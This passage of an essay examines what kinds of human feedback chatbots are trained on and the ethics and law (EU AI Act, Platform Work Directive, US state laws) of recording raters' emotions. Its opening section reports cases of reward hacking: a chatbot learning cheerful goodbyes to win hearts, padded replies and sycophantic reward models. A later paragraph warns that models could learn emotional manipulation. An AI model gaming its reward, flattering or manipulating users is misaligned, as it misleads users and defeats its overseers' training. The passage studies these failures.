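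The other experiments suggest that pressure matters but isn't the whole explanation. Tripling the weight on hearts made the goodbyes more repetitive and reduced helpfulness further. But the smaller weight had already produced about 60% of the increase in replies containing "bye", so using a lower weight reduced the problem without removing it. One of Nie and colleagues' updates failed even though annotators' choices were the main reward. On conversations from users, their reward model scored the update's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but the amount of use fell by 2.9%. They now treat a rate above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting the reward.

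The training method matters as well. Zhu and colleagues' balanced weighting worked well for choosing among replies. But when they used it as the reward in reinforcement learning, the chatbot's replies grew from 116 to 253 words while adding little content, and users disengaged more often.

Some of the failures occurred because the feedback came too early. A person who sends a heart after a pleasant goodbye doesn't yet know whether the advice was good, and OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for the problems with its update. Hindsight training shows that the same kind of verbal rating can be much more useful when people give it after seeing the result. But later signals are harder to learn from. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only predicted return visits, predicted retention rose less than half as much as with the balanced weighting, because a single reply has so little effect on whether someone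 comes back.

Who gives the signal may matter too. Shapira and colleagues suggest that reward models will be more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the replies, because those people will favour answers that match their own mistakes. They haven't tested this, but it would affect users' considered judgments as much as their heart reactions.

The component of attitude that the data records still affects what goes wrong. Rewarding heart reactions led to cheerful goodbyes, rewarding replies on X seems to have favoured posts that people wanted to argue with, and using stated preferences left out political opponents. A feeling of warmth also contains no information about whether a date is correct, and waiting longer or training more gently doesn't change that.

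No study here varied only whether the data recorded judgment, feeling or behaviour. A developer could do this by collecting a considered choice, a report of feeling and a record of behaviour from the same users about the same pairs of answers, and training a reward model on each. They could then use each reward model to train a chatbot, let all three chatbots move equally far from the original model, and compare how often they flattered people, got facts wrong or gave advice that users later regretted. Collecting the choices and reports of feeling again a month later would show how much of any difference was due to timing.

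## Whether raters' feelings should be recorded

Whether developers should record raters' feelings depends on the method of collection as well as its accuracy. Suppose a camera could measure feelings accurately. A rater with a bad back marks answer A as better, and the software correctly detects that they found it a chore. The developer now has better data, but it also knows something the rater didn't choose to share. If the developer asked the rater instead, the rater could decline to answer.

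### Who might benefit

People who can't easily speak or type have the most to gain from having their feelings recorded, and the EEG decoder that detected satisfaction with images was designed for them. Preference data that come only from people who can press buttons leave out what these users want. Most communication aids, however, rely on something the user does on purpose, such as looking at a letter, so the user can also stay silent. A satisfaction decoder takes away that choice unless it asks users to confirm what it has detected, which some could do with their eyes.

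Recording feelings might also protect raters. Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling text for OpenAI through the outsourcing company Sama. They read descriptions of child sexual abuse and torture so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such text. All four workers he interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. In 2025 Varsha Bansal reported in the *Guardian* on raters who evaluate Google's AI for the contractor GlobalLogic. One described anxiety and panic attacks from the pressure of completing dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each.

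These accounts come from a few people, and the Kenyan workers were labelling toxic text rather than comparing answers, so we can't tell how common distress is among raters. Software that detected when a rater was becoming upset could offer them a break before they asked. But people can tell without a sensor that ten minutes is too short or that descriptions of torture are upsetting. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid people to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. They warned participants about the content, encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate and asked about their emotions in a questionnaire. Participants generally said they enjoyed the work.

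Feelings can also reflect qualities that people struggle to put into words, like whatever the students liked about the Monet poster. This is a good reason to ask raters how an answer made them feel, but a weaker reason to film them, because a rater can say that a poem moved them without explaining why.

### Consent from people who need the work

A rater who needs the job may agree to be filmed because they are afraid to refuse. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employees probably cannot refuse their employer freely.

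Few of us object when people wear heart monitors in paid experiments, but those people can usually leave early, have an ethics committee looking out for them and don't depend on the researchers for next month's rent. Raters may lack these protections, which weakens the argument that it would be paternalistic to stop them selling their reactions when they already sell their judgments. A developer could try to match those conditions by giving raters who refuse the same pay and amount of work, and by keeping refusals hidden from managers. If most raters then turned the camera off, we would have reason to doubt that they had agreed freely before.

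Raters may also not know what they are agreeing to, because a recording can reveal much more than which answer someone liked. Jacob Kröger and colleagues (2020) reviewed research on eye tracking and found that gaze can hold clues to a person's age, ethnicity, health, drug use and sexual interests. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed pictures of bank cards, digits and other things to people wearing cheap EEG headsets. They could use the brain responses to guess details such as someone's bank or the first digit of their PIN better than chance. They had to choose the pictures for that purpose, so an ordinary rating session wouldn't reveal a PIN. But a company that keeps raw recordings can analyse them years later, using methods that didn't exist when the rater agreed to be recorded.

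### Reactions that people don't stand behind

Raters can choose whether to leave a comment, and can correct a label after checking a fact, but they can't choose whether they find a cruel joke funny. If a rater laughs at one and then marks it as the worse answer, the label records what they think a chatbot should say. A developer who trains on the laugh is using a reaction the rater rejected.

Even if a rater's laugh is sincere and their label is for show, it doesn't follow that the laugh should influence what the chatbot tells other people, because someone can sincerely wish they hadn't laughed. Supporters of affect data might say that this sincerity makes the data valuable, and that could be a good argument for studying the laugh.

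Raters who know that a camera is scoring their faces may also start to perform the reactions they think the developer wants, which could spoil the data. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild described a similar problem in 1983, when she used the term "emotional labour" for the way airlines required flight attendants to produce friendly feelings as part of the job. Performing reactions could also strain the raters, since a 2011 meta-analysis by Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe found that people who fake their expressions more at work tend to be more emotionally exhausted.

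Recording feelings also creates a risk for users. A model that has learned which replies make people feel needed can comfort a lonely person, or keep them paying for a subscription. Training on heart reactions had already taught one chatbot to say cheerful goodbyes. More accurate measures of feeling wouldn't remove this danger and might increase it, since a model would get better at producing real feelings and not just hearts. Considered judgments can reward emotional manipulation too, but a rater who notices it can mark the reply down, whereas a pulse reading doesn't show whether the rater approves of what raised it.

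### Whose feelings would count for less

A measure that works well on average can still work badly for some people. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial emotion-recognition systems, one of them made by Microsoft. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and the non-Microsoft system rated Black players as angrier even when they smiled as much as white players. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering software that infers emotions from faces.

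Systems that infer emotion from faces may misread autistic people, who often express emotions differently from the people in the training data, and people with Parkinson's disease, which can make a face less mobile. Standard EEG electrodes also make poorer contact through thick, curly hair.

A decoder that is less accurate for some raters is unfair to them and also affects what the model learns. Suppose it correctly identifies which of two answers someone enjoyed more 90% of the time for most raters, but 60% of the time for autistic raters. If everyone enjoys answer A more, the decoder reports A for 90% of most raters, which is 40 points above an even split, and for 60% of autistic raters, which is only 10 points above. An autistic rater's reaction therefore moves the average a quarter as much as another rater's. If raters reported their reactions by pressing a button instead, everyone's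 would count equally.

### The EU ban on inferring workers' emotions

The European Union has already decided part of this question. Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act bans the sale or use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) points out that the original 2021 proposal didn't include this ban. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

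Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from people's biometric data. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret biometric data broadly to include faces, voices, gait, typing rhythm, eye movements, heartbeats and EEG, whether or not the data can identify anyone. The guidelines also list satisfaction and amusement as emotions, so an employer in the EU couldn't use the EEG satisfaction decoder on its raters.

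The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the workplace ban remains. The new prohibitions concern non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), from the same month, repeat the 2024 definition of emotion recognition.

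Here is how the ban would apply to three ways of finding out how an employed rater felt about answer A:

| Method | Does AI infer an emotion? | Does it use biometric data? | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam software detects boredom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rater marks their mood on a scale | No | No | No |
| Software detects annoyance in the wording of a critique | Yes | No | Not on the Commission's interpretation |

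The ban clearly covers the webcam case, and a developer would probably struggle to get around it by training on a count of smiles without mentioning happiness. The European Commission says that merely observing a smile isn't emotion recognition, and gives the example of a broadcaster counting how often its presenters smile at the camera. But the exemption ends when someone uses the smiles to infer emotions, and it is hard to see why a developer would reward smiles except as a sign that the rater was pleased. Renaming the data wouldn't help much either, because the Commission warns against avoiding the ban "by referring to attitudes" and treats software that infers students' interest and attention as banned. Using gaze data to infer which answer interested a rater would probably be banned too.

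For now, a developer can analyse raters' comments for emotion but not their typing patterns. The permission for text is less certain, because Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission limits the ban to biometric data to match the definition in Article 3(39), but its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the court read the ban literally, it could cover software that infers annoyance from the comment "correct, but a slog".

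The European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly, limiting therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and safety uses to the protection of life and health. An employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression, or to measure general stress or job satisfaction. This rules out most ways a well-meaning company might use a camera to notice distressed raters. The company could still detect tiredness, which the Act treats as a physical state rather than an emotion. The Commission also accepts uses that help employees with autism or improve accessibility for blind or deaf people, so a disabled rater who needs such a device to do the job may be allowed to use it.

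The Act's exclusion for research, testing and development on AI systems before they reach the market also looks to me like a weak defence for a developer doing routine rating work. The chatbot may be unfinished, but the emotion software would already be in use on the raters. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the exclusion is still there.

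The ban doesn't protect users, so a company may analyse its customers' emotions if it complies with the Act's other requirements and data protection law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) describe a system that tracks gamers' faces and gaze to find out which parts of a game need improvement. This is very close to what a chatbot developer might want to do, and the Commission classes it as high-risk, not prohibited. Companies have had to tell people about such systems since August 2026, but the main rules for high-risk uses of this kind won't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated. Treating workers and users differently makes sense if the worry is pressure from an employer, since a user can close the app, but it makes less sense if the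 worry is what the model learns.

### Contract raters

The ban still applies when raters are contractors, as many are. The European Commission defines a workplace as any physical or virtual space where people do tasks for an employer or an organisation they are affiliated to, whatever their status. The definition also covers self-employed people and job applicants.

Location matters more, because the Act covers companies established in the EU, and foreign companies if someone uses their system's output there. A French developer that filmed raters in Nairobi would seem to be covered. A Californian developer that did the same might not be, even if it later sold the chatbot in France, because the emotion software's output, a set of scores, would never leave California. Some of the raters who most need protection work outside the EU, as the Kenyan example shows.

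Raters in the EU who find work through an online platform have further protection under the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024. Under Article 7, platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process "any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of a worker. The rule covers contractors and people who work through an intermediary. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reads the rule as an absolute ban that a worker's consent can't lift.

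Article 7 covers more than biometric data, so it could apply to the two methods that the AI Act allows. A platform that used raters' mood scores or the tone of their critiques to decide who got more work would almost certainly break the rule. It is less clear whether the rule applies if a rater reports that answer B was comforting and the platform only passes this on to the developer. The report describes the rater's emotional state, but it is also the work they were hired to do. A careful platform would keep such answers out of the software that evaluates its workers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so courts have had little chance to consider the point.

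### American state laws and UNESCO

American states mostly regulate how companies collect data about the body, instead of banning emotion recognition at work. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to explain in writing why it collects someone's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry, and to get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the law negligently and $5,000 if it does so intentionally or recklessly. Software that maps a rater's face to read their expression could fall under this law, although companies have argued in court that the law covers only data that can identify someone. The law also lets an employer make signing the release a condition of employment, a form of consent that European regulators would distrust.

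Colorado and California passed the first state laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. California's definition covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, so it includes EEG and arguably skin conductance, but it excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, such as a person's face. California's privacy law also covers employees and contractors, who can ask a company to limit how it uses their sensitive data. The general privacy laws of Colorado and Connecticut exclude people acting as employees, so their rules on neural data would give little protection to a rater who wears an EEG cap at work.

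UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. Unlike the state laws, it also covers data such as eye movements that can reveal mental states without measuring the brain. It warns against using neurotechnology at work to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees, and calls for explicit consent.

### Less intrusive ways to record feelings

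Developers could process the recordings on the rater's device and send only a result such as "preferred B". This would address much of the worry about what raw recordings reveal. But the rater still couldn't withhold the reaction, and the law may treat this software the same way as software that sends the recordings. The European Commission gives the example of a smart watch that infers its wearer's mood, and says it makes no difference if only the wearer sees the result.

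Pooling the data would let a developer learn how a group reacted without learning how any one person did. One method adapts a survey technique that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Each device sends the rater's true reaction 75% of the time and the opposite 25% of the time. If 60% of raters enjoyed a joke, the share of devices reporting enjoyment will be

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55

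Nobody can be sure that a particular rater laughed, but the developer knows the error rate, so it can still calculate the 60% figure. It needs about four times as many raters to get the same precision.

This protects a rater's individual reactions better than it protects their overall rate of enjoyment. A rater who enjoys 60% of answers will generate about 110 reports of enjoyment in 200 tasks, while one who enjoys 30% will generate about 80. Chance usually moves these totals by only about 7, so after a day or two the platform could tell which rater enjoyed fewer answers, unless it also removed the link between reports and raters. Pooling doesn't necessarily satisfy the law either. Under the European Commission's draft, a system that judges a concert audience's mood by reading individuals still counts as emotion recognition.

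Developers can reduce the risk to users by using affect data only for evaluation, not training, as they can with hearts. This changes nothing for raters, because the camera still records their faces.

Voluntary self-report avoids more of the objections. A rater can skip the question or reconsider an answer, and the developer receives only what the rater chose to say. Self-report works equally well for people whose faces a camera misreads. A developer can reduce the remaining risks by asking about the AI's response ("Did this make you laugh?") rather than about the rater ("How are you feeling today?"), and by letting raters choose "I'd rather not say" without losing pay.

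Self-reports leave out reactions that raters hide or don't notice, and raters who need the work may still give the answers they think the developer wants. Accurate sensors could detect some of those reactions, but a developer can look for them in a small study of volunteers who are free to leave, without filming its workforce every day. The case for sensors is much stronger for people who can't answer questions at all, provided that they, or someone they trust, can switch the device off.
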